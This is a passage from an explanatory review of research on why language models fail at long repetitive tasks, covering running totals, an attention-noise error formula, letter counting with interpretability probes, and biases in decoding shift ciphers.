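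Self-conditioning starts only after the model has made a mistake, so it can't affect task accuracy, which counts only runs without any mistakes. It can explain why average step accuracy falls, but not why Qwen3-32B's flawless runs ended so early. Length is one possible cause. Another is that the sums get harder as the total drifts away from zero, typically to around 200 in either direction after 15 turns and nearer 600 after 100. The experiment with an error-free history doesn't separate these two causes.

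Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows how harder steps can look like a model getting worse over a long run. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records without visible reasoning, numbering each one, adding two integers and reporting whether the record's code had appeared before. The model numbered all 8,000 steps correctly, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Part of the increase came from the test's design, because codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could reappear only late in a run. The model didn't miss more of the codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier late in a run, but it did start to report new codes as repeats. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no previous mistakes of any kind, although this result is based on five late errors in each of two sets of runs.

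Serval also edited the history so that one record number was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each of these later steps would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, because the model kept adding one. When Serval repeated the true number before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A model can therefore give a long series of wrong answers by applying a sound rule to a wrong starting value. Serval points out that the model could also have been continuing a pattern of increasing numbers, which would look the same.

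Copying is a simpler way for mistakes to spread. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. In the running-total task, an old wrong total is seldom a plausible next answer, so the models in that task must have picked up something more general than a particular answer.

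### Escaping from earlier mistakes

Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. They suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Another possible reason they give is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently.

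The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. If they added up all the words again from the start, wrong earlier totals couldn't mislead them, but they would be doing a different and longer calculation than carrying the total forward. The result would then show that they avoid relying on earlier totals, but not whether they could resist a wrong one they had to use.

Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their reasoning were still affected by errors in the history. Their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, while Qwen3's was removed, so the comparison doesn't show whether Qwen3 was less affected because of its training or because of the removal. Removing old turns helped Gemma 3 12B when it wasn't reasoning. This is easy to do when only the latest total matters, but it would erase information that other tasks need.

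Telling Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before continuing helped in the early turns, but the checks used up the space for text sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Correcting the history can even hurt performance when the mistake also exists somewhere else. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, interrupted agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid, edited the record of their actions and had another model take over. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful information. Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%,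 perhaps because the new model assumed that this entry was finished. In the running-total task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting it there leaves no other copy of the mistake.

How much self-conditioning matters in ordinary use is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of AI agents and estimated that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. In many of them, the agent repeated the same unsuccessful action. Such descriptions can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, since an agent that couldn't find a better action would also repeat itself.

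### Long sums in a single reply

Visible reasoning also lets a model add many numbers within one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could sum in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without visible reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, couldn't get beyond six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The table gives results for four commercial models, with the step accuracy that the horizon formula implies when s is 0.8.

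| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's horizon was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their implied step accuracies differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. These figures are from 2025, and there doesn't appear to be a published rerun with the leading models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

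A network could in theory learn to add a whole list at once rather than step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested a task that is harder to do in parallel, multiplying a series of small matrices (grids of numbers). No model could multiply even two matrices without visible reasoning, but the models did much better with it.

In a more recent test, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to calculate MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a short code. The calculation took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and one wrong digit would ruin the result. With one provider's version of the model, the code was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. That is a step accuracy of about 99.75% by the horizon formula.

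Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a code. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20% and the implied step accuracy to 99.2%. That would be too harsh on the development runs that someone had stopped, but other runs ended early or got stuck in a loop.

Removing gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from the conversation made it succeed far less often. That reasoning seems to have contained working notes that the model used in later calls. Qwen3 did well without its earlier reasoning in the running-total task, where every word it needed was in the conversation.

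### How small attention errors could add up

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that no unified theory yet predicts how performance declines on long tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, ICML 2026) proposes a formula for a narrow class of repetitive tasks.

Their explanation starts with attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes a new one. To write the next digit of a sum, a network needs one digit from each number and a carry, and should ignore everything else. If the attention weights are slightly off, the other digits influence the result a little, and a longer sum contains more of them.

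Raju and Netrapalli assume that the real model behaves like a copy of a network that does the task perfectly, but with slightly wrong settings. Before writing a token, a network produces a list of numbers and picks the token that matches it most closely. A small error in the list doesn't change which token is closest, so they assume that the model writes a wrong token only when the error exceeds a threshold.

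Raju and Netrapalli then work out how likely this is. The error can push the output in q directions, where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. They assume that the push in each direction follows a bell curve whose spread depends on the length of the task, c. If small errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, so 100 of them add up to only about ten times the size of one, compared with 100 times if they all push the same way. Raju and Netrapalli assume that they all push the same way, because the same small error can recur many times in a task that uses only ten different digits.

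These assumptions lead to the formula

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form, which stops the integral at a chosen point. The ratio is the probability that the error stays below the threshold. The parameter r measures how noisy the model is, so that rc² is the average squared error divided by the square of the threshold. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

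accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, then rc² is 0.25 at length 50, and accuracy is 1 − e^(−4), or 98%. At length 100, rc² is 1 and accuracy is 63%. At length 200, rc² is 4 and accuracy is 22%. The table compares these accuracies with those from a constant error rate that also gives 63% at length 100.

| Length | Attention formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
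| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With the threshold, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply than with a constant error rate, so the drop looks even more like the point at which a method stops working. On extremely long tasks, however, the accuracy predicted by the attention formula falls more slowly than with a constant error rate.

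Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all using reasoning. They ran about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing a list, multiplying long numbers, adding binary numbers and writing the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The formula matched the results well in nearly every case, while a constant error rate did not.

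The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would violate their assumption that it behaves like one fixed network. When the prompt prescribed a particular method of addition, the formula worked for this model too.

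### What a good fit shows

Raju and Netrapalli propose that models fail on long tasks because noise accumulates, rather than because their reasoning collapses. In several tests, including the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the full algorithm, so the models didn't have to discover it. Raju and Netrapalli take the noise explanation's good fit to the results as evidence that the models followed the algorithm and made small random errors.

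The addition result gives this some support, because the formula stopped fitting where a model may have switched methods and fit again when the model had to use one method. But the formula has two adjustable parameters for each model and task, which makes it easier to fit a smooth decline. Some fitted values also don't suit the explanation. For a task in which the models repeatedly multiplied and added small numbers, q was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For addition with a prescribed method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens.

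The fit also can't show whether the small errors tend to go in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula worked about equally well when they assumed the errors were unrelated. They prefer to assume that the errors go in the same direction because this gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Since both accounts of what happens inside the network fit the curve, it is weak evidence for either.

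Even a wrong method can make accuracy fall steadily as the numbers get longer. A program might add long numbers correctly except that it drops any carry that has to pass through two consecutive columns that each add up to nine. In random numbers, the chance that such a carry starts at a given column is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. The program would therefore get about 80% of sums right with 50 digits, 64% with 100 and 41% with 200. A constant rate of random errors would produce almost exactly the same decline, although this program's only fault is a wrong rule for carrying.

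An average over several models can also hide the pattern. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. With a constant error rate per step, it would have fallen from 63% to 0.02%. The average fell more slowly partly because it mixes weak models, which fail even on short procedures, with strong models, which stay accurate on much longer ones. The models also failed in different ways, with some outputs containing arithmetic errors and others skipping steps or never giving an answer.

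A better test is to change the task in a way that should help if the theory is right. If irrelevant digits distract the model, labelling each digit with its position should make the right ones easier to pick out. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, so that every digit carried such a label. The fitted formula implies that the length at which accuracy drops to about 60% rose from 7 digits to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also gave more detailed instructions for the calculation, which may account for some of the improvement.

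Researchers can also give a model the same problems several times and check where it goes wrong. The faulty addition program would fail on the same sums every time, just after a long carry, while random noise would produce errors in different places. Pai and Xian found that gpt-oss-120b skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 rounds in the MD5 calculation in seven long runs, and never did so in a successful run. Accumulating noise would be unlikely to remove the same eight rounds each time, so the model probably tracked its position in the procedure incorrectly.

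## Counting repeated letters

Counting identical letters is even simpler than keeping a running total, because the model has nothing to look up and only ever adds one. Dai and Fan used this task in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) to argue that language models only appear to follow rules. They also examined an open model's internals to find out why its counting fails.

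### Finding the limit

The model must count how many times a letter occurs in a row such as "a, a, a, a". It has to reply with a single whole number and can't use tools. Unlike the letters in "strawberry", these are separated in the text, so splitting it into tokens shouldn't hide them.

Dai and Fan measured the stable counting capacity of 126 model variants, meaning the longest row that each could count reliably. They started with 16 rows of random lengths around 32. If the model's answers were off by less than 5% of that length on average, they moved on to rows about twice as long. Once the model failed, they narrowed the search to lengths between its longest success and its shortest failure. Because the lengths were random, a model couldn't pass by repeating one plausible number.

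With the 5% allowance, a model could miscount rows of about 100 letters by four every time and still pass. Dai and Fan removed the allowance in their November revision, where they tested every length in turn and accepted only exact answers. They redefined capacity as the length at which a model goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. The highest capacity was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median for models released in 2026 was 56, although these models can typically take in about a million tokens.

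Changing the letter or the separator can move the limit a long way.

| Model | "a" with commas | Greek alpha with commas | A Chinese character with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
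| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 32 | 11 | 17 |

Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so only the large gaps in the table are meaningful. The number of tokens per item explains almost none of the variation within a model. In May, Dai and Fan concluded from such variation that the models have no abstract counter that works for every symbol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits that description, but across 16 models, the model accounted for 77% of the variation and the symbols for only 6%. The counting limit therefore depends mostly on the model, although some symbols interfere badly with counting in some models.

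### Answers past the limit

A model's count is nearly always exactly right below its limit. Above that limit, the models in the May study often gave round numbers such as 500 (the most common wrong guess), 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. Dai and Fan took this as evidence against a continuous estimate, which should produce errors that grow smoothly.

Some models that get the total wrong still get its last digits right. In the November tests, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past the limit were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 attempts, on rows of up to 479 letters. Guessing would give the right digit about one time in ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may have counted in groups and missed one.

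In the May study, 501 of 9,797 replies contained no valid number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained fragments of code. Dai and Fan suggested that when a model loses count, it also loses some control over the format of its answer. Their later audit only partly supports this. Of 3,887 replies in the wrong format, 2,041 came from models that used up their token allowance before answering, which is an auxiliary factor. But the other formatting errors did become more common past the counting limit, including in models that weren't reasoning.

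### Numbering the letters and using code

Visible reasoning gives a model space to number the items, as a person who loses count can do on paper, but it helps surprisingly little. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in capacity was zero. Quadrupling the token limit for the models that had reached it moved the median by only one item.

The reasoning texts suggest why models miscount. A model that writes "1. a, 2. a, 3. a" is numbering letters it has just written, and nothing connects its 57th "a" to the 57th "a" in the prompt. Stopping at the right number requires the very count the model is supposed to find. One model numbered up to 1,000 and then wrote that this had been "a simulation of counting to 1000". In 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning.

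Some large gains don't show in the median. DeepSeek V3.1 could count only 15 letters when it answered immediately, but at least 84 with reasoning and the larger token limit. The 15-letter limit was therefore a poor measure of what the model could do.

A model that can run code could count a row of any length with a one-line program, but it has to give the program the right row. When Dai and Fan told two models to copy the row into a tool without counting it, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied accurately up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini left out blocks of letters and Claude added extra ones. A tool that reads the original text would avoid these mistakes. Even with copying, using a tool would extend Claude Sonnet 5's range about fivefold, from about 90 letters to 448.

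### A second task at the same time

If counting uses a limited internal resource, a second task might use some of it up. In May, Dai and Fan had GPT-5.4 mini count markers while it answered questions about reasoning, code, mathematics or general knowledge. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Keeping a second count interfered less. Dai and Fan concluded that counting and complex problem-solving compete for the same internal resource.

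Most of this effect disappeared under closer testing. In November, Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash several kinds of second task. In single measurements, applying a rule to a row of digits appeared to cut capacity by about a third, but the effect disappeared when they measured each condition five times. The one clear effect that remained was in Claude Sonnet 5, which could count 95 letters on average when counting was its only task, but only 63 while it also followed a chain of words that pointed to one another. Extra text can cause a similar drop even without a demanding task. In Qwen3.6 35B, two control tasks that the model answered correctly cut its capacity roughly in half.

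### Inside Gemma 3 27B

Wrong answers alone can't show whether a model has lost the count or has the count and fails to report it. Dai and Fan therefore examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. It made its first mistake at 27 letters. On longer strings it settled on 60 as its answer, and on still longer ones it settled on 100.

They fitted probes at four depths in the network, using the activations at the last position before the answer. They used each probe to find a single direction in which the activations changed steadily as the row got longer. The probes' outputs tracked the true count closely while the model counted correctly, but stopped doing so at the length where its answers went wrong.

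Next, they checked whether the model still gave the right number the highest score but made a mistake when writing it. They supplied the correct answer format and compared the model's score for the correct number with its scores for other numbers. The correct number had a clear lead for short rows, but the lead shrank near the limit, and past the limit a wrong number often scored higher. This rules out an unlucky random choice as the cause of the errors and makes a formatting problem unlikely.

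The researchers also tried activation patching to check whether the model uses the count. While the model read a row of ten letters, they replaced some of its activations with those from rows of 1 to 26 letters. Replacing the activations at the letters changed the answer most around layer 31. Replacing only those at the last position had an effect later, around layer 51. The model apparently tracks its progress along the row in the middle layers and passes the result to the last position shortly before it answers.

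They concluded from this evidence that the model has a limited number of internal states that stand for successive counts, "analogous to counting on fingers", and that it guesses when it runs out of them.

The patching supports the first half of that explanation better than the second. All the donor rows were short enough for the model to count, so the experiment shows how it gets right answers. The claim that the count vanishes depends mostly on the probes, which the researchers fitted only to successful runs. A probe fitted to counts up to 26 may fail at 27 because the count is gone, or because the model represents larger counts in a way the probe can't detect. In another 40 trials, the researchers moved the activations to where a larger count should be according to the probe, but this didn't reliably correct the answers.

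### How a model tracks the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, shows what a working counter can look like and why a simple probe can mislead. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the characters since the last line break, work out the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. In one example, lines hold 50 characters and the current line already has 42, so there is no room for "aluminum".

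When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

Researchers found ten features inside a language model that respond to different ranges of the character count. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Together, the features trace a curve through six dimensions of the model's activations. Parts of the attention mechanism rotate this curve so that the current count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which signals that the end of the line is near. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

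To test this account, the researchers replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got worse mainly where a line break should have come next.

The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to find an input that causes a new failure, which is unusually good evidence for the account. Some of the attention heads that attend to the start of a line also respond to "@@", a marker in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most other pairs of characters had a much smaller effect.

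A linear probe, which assumes the count lies along a straight line, was very accurate here (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), even though the model represents the count on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues began the project with linear probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The probes in Gemma 3 27B were also linear. If Gemma's count follows a curve too, a linear probe could be inaccurate where the curve bends away from the line.

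Claude 3.5 Haiku's counter is also imprecise. Probes in an early layer were typically off by about five characters. Later layers can refine the estimate, and a small error often doesn't matter when the model is judging whether a word fits. The same error would make almost every answer wrong in Dai and Fan's test, which requires an exact number.

### Whether the count is lost or unused

Other studies of counting failures contradict the claim that the count vanishes. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra recovered the count from the activations of two models with about 30 billion parameters, even when the models' answers were wrong. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Sohan Venkatesh also found the correct count inside models that gave wrong answers, and traced the errors to a late part of the network that overwrites the count.

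The November version of Dai and Fan's study comes closer to these results. Dai and Fan fitted new probes to six open models and tested each probe on counts it hadn't seen during fitting. This matters because each activation contains so many numbers that a probe can match a few dozen counts perfectly by chance. Just past the limit, the estimate from an early layer kept rising in five of the six models, by about a third to a half of an item for each extra letter, but the estimate from the last layer they examined fell. The early layers still contained a rough estimate of the length, but the probes almost never recovered the exact number. Some of the disagreement between the studies may depend on how precise a count must be to be considered present.

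Rows that mix the target letter with other items provide better evidence that models fail to use information they have. The six models were exactly right only 10% to 48% of the time, even though the target appeared few enough times for them to count it in a plain row. Probes got within one of the correct count in 43% to 86% of trials, and for four of the six models they did so more often than the model itself. The answers alone would suggest that these models hadn't registered how often the letter appeared.

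The probes still don't show how a model arrives at its answer, because the quantity that is easiest to read is evidently not the one that determines the output. When Dai and Fan changed only that quantity at the last position before the answer, the answer almost never changed. When they copied all the activations at that position from another row, in the last layer they examined, each model gave the other row's answer in all 20 of its trials.

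Shifting the running count at the letters themselves worked better. In three of the six models, a shift in the middle layers moved the answer in the same direction, though by less than the full amount. In the other three, it had almost no effect at the depths tested. Past the limit, it had no clear effect in any model.

### Whether gradual noise could cause a sudden collapse

In the previous section, steadily accumulating noise produced drops in accuracy that looked as if a method had reached its limit. In the counting tests, accuracy fell too abruptly for the simplest versions of that explanation. In repeated tests, GPT-5.4 was right at least 80% of the time up to 205 letters and at most 20% of the time from 216 letters on. With a constant error rate per letter and the same halfway point, its accuracy would have fallen from 80% at 67 letters to 20% at 483. Even under the attention-noise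 formula, with q set to 2, it would have fallen from 80% at 137 letters to 20% at 367.

GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy is one of the more abrupt. For the nine models where Dai and Fan could measure it, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a range of lengths equal to between 5% and 43% of the model's capacity, typically about a tenth. Almost every model also gave some correct answers at lengths greater than the one where it made its first mistake.

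Within that narrow range, the errors look random, unlike those of the addition program with the faulty carrying rule. When Dai and Fan repeated the test five times, a model's results at a given length agreed across repetitions about as often as independent attempts would.

Noise could still explain the collapse if it becomes much more harmful near the limit. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of the count, with errors that follow a bell curve, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. It will be right 80% of the time if the typical error is about 0.4 items, and 20% of the time if it is about 2, so the error would have to grow fivefold over a short range of counts. Bai and Mehrotra found that the activations for neighbouring large counts are three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. If this crowding set in just before the limit, it would have nearly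 the same effect as a fivefold increase in noise. They also report that counting fails as this arrangement changes.

Crowding alone would make a model confuse 80 with 81, but not with 500. An answer of 500 needs a further explanation, perhaps a bias toward common round numbers when no answer is clearly more probable than the others.

### Whether a finite counter can follow a rule

In May, Dai and Fan drew a much broader conclusion from the models' finite set of internal states. They wrote that once a model uses up its states, "the illusion of rule following disappears", and that none of the models can stably execute simple learned rules.

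A model that counts correctly only over a limited range may still have a counting mechanism. A mechanical counter with three wheels can't go past 999, but it adds one correctly at every step until then. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line counter also covers a limited range, and the model uses it to apply the same comparison to lines of many different widths. Whether a model has a counting mechanism depends on whether it updates its count in a regular way or merely recognises rows of familiar lengths.

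Dai and Fan have since found evidence of regular updating. They took gpt-oss-20b's activations for the last eight items of one row, inserted them near the end of a row with a different length, and then added more letters. If the model carries a count forward, its answer should be the count from the first row plus the number of new letters. The model gave exactly that number in 10 of 13 trials and was off by at most one in 12 of the 13. Two other models gave the exact number less often, in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 trials. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) also describes an internal counter that advances with each item.

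People have similar trouble with long rows. They can estimate a quantity at a glance, but exact counting requires a deliberate procedure that pairs each item with one number word in a fixed order (Hou et al., 2025). Someone who had to count 200 identical letters on a screen without pointing would probably lose their place, even though they know how to add one. The comparison is limited because a person can mark each letter and recount. Many models also recounted in their reasoning, some until they ran out of tokens, but they were counting copies of the row that they had written themselves.

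The models can also follow other rules for much longer than they can count. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count about 90 letters, followed chains of roughly 300 words in which each word pointed to the next. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions without reaching a limit. Dai and Fan now argue that counting is hard because the items are identical, so a model can't attach a number it has written to a particular place in the row. This would also explain why models that could solve Checker Jumping miscopied its long rows of identical checkers. Their new claim is narrower than the one they made in May and has better evidence.

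Counting capacity may still help predict performance on longer tasks. Across 24 models, it was strongly correlated with the length of the software tasks they can complete, as measured by METR, even after Dai and Fan controlled for the models' general ability. But counting capacity fell from about 620 letters in Claude Opus 4.6 to 133 or fewer in Claude Opus 4.8, while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, rose. METR's figures don't include Opus 4.8, so they don't show whether its ability to complete long tasks also fell.

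Researchers could test the new explanation by having models count rows of different words, with reasoning allowed. A model could then write each word next to its number and check it against the prompt. If identical items are the main obstacle, counting capacity should rise sharply. Without reasoning, it might not rise at all, since models that answer immediately also miscount lists of words.

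## Decoding ciphers and adding numbers

Models that miscount often answer with a round number such as 500. Wrong answers that follow a pattern like this reveal more than a low score does, because random errors would vary more widely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They used the way language models are trained to predict which answers the models would get wrong when decoding a simple cipher, and what the models would write instead.

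### A cipher by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". In rot-13, the shift is 13, so "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding it means numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtracting 13 from each letter's number, and adding 26 to any result below 1.

| Coded letter | Position | Minus 13 | Position after any correction | Decoded letter |
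|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | −11 | 15 | o |
| j | 10 | −3 | 23 | w |
| y | 25 | 12 | 12 | l |

The same procedure works for every shift and every string of letters. Nothing in it depends on whether the result makes sense.

### Predicting the errors

McCoy and colleagues reasoned that training by next-token prediction, or autoregression, should leave a bias toward likely text even in tasks with only one right answer. They expressed the idea with Bayes' rule:

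P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text.

Suppose a model is decoding a sentence about building "a bridge of their bjy". Its reading of the letters favours "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely in such a sentence, so "own" wins by 100 to 1. If its reading of the letters favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, "owl" would win by 100 to 1. The bias towards likely words should therefore matter most where a model decodes least reliably. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

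They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They also expected the likelihood of the input to matter, but less than that of the output.

### Owls and famous sayings

To test the first prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length to make less likely versions, then shuffled the words in those to make very unlikely versions. In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The coded texts were about equally improbable in each group, so the difference in accuracy came from the probability of the answers.

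The wrong answers reveal more than the scores. In another test, the researchers replaced one word in each sentence with a similar but implausible one. Both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the implausible one, which was correct. GPT-4 turned "owl" back into "own", "otters" into "others" and "beige responsibility" into "big responsibility". A model that got the last letter of "owl" wrong at random would write "own" only one time in 25.

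The bias toward likely text grew stronger with less familiar ciphers, as the argument from Bayes' rule implies. With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were often unrelated to the message. One sentence about a university professor became the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another became a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". GPT-4's answers also included words from its instructions. With a shift of 2, it decoded "This decision" as "This decryption", which is less likely in general but fits a prompt about ciphers.

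### Common and rare tasks

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and Julius Caesar is said to have used a shift of 3. Internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences for each of these three shifts and less than 3% for every other shift.

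A general procedure for shifting letters along the alphabet could hardly work for shifts of 1 and 3 but fail for 2, so GPT-4 evidently relied on something specific to the familiar shifts when it had to answer directly. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues sampled.

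In a sorting task used as a control, GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% respectively, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

The prediction about inputs was also correct. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones, a much smaller gap than in decoding. This makes the theory more convincing, because a vague claim that models prefer familiar text does not predict which effect is larger.

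McCoy and colleagues argued that some cases are harder for models than others, but said explicitly that they weren't claiming models can't do the harder ones. They mostly asked the models to answer immediately. Asking the models to write out their steps improved decoding considerably, but they still did better with likely sentences and common shifts.

### Right letters, wrong word

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked what kind of process produces the answer when a model writes out its steps. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode shift ciphers one letter at a time, using every shift from 1 to 25. The decoded words had seven letters each, and some were common while others were nonsense. Each possible process should produce a different pattern of results.

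| Way of decoding | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact rule | Perfect for every shift |
| Rule with random slips | Lower the further each letter has to move |
| Memorised examples | High only for common shifts |
| Preference for likely text | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

All three models showed the last three patterns at once. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again towards 25. The rise makes sense if a model can also shift letters forward, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. GPT-4 sometimes seemed to confuse the two directions, moving a letter forward by the number of places it should have gone back. That is a recognisable mistake in carrying out a procedure, and we would not expect it from a model that only recalled examples. Accuracy also jumped at 13, the most familiar shift, even though it requires the most movement.

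Prabhakar and colleagues then compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for two of the shifts, with 100 words in each group.

| Shift | Words | All letters correct in the steps | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Common | 16% | 70% |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16% | 26% |

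GPT-4 decoded individual letters about equally well whether or not they formed a real word. Nearly all of the difference arose when it combined the letters into a final answer. For example, if its steps gave S, T, A and Z, it might answer "STAY". This often corrected decoding errors in common words, but it introduced errors into nonsense words that GPT-4 had decoded correctly. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 got every letter of 21 nonsense words right but gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them.

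GPT-4's steps show a single noisy decoding procedure followed by a biased last step. If only its final answers were scored, GPT-4 would seem to decode common words more than six times as well as nonsense. At a shift of 13, it may also have recalled memorised answers directly from the coded words, which would explain why it recovered from wrong letters more often than at a shift of 4.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with sequences of numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a bias toward likely words, because using numbers also removes the need to know each letter's place in the alphabet.

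The written letters did contribute to the answer. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached without any steps.

### How much of the effect survived

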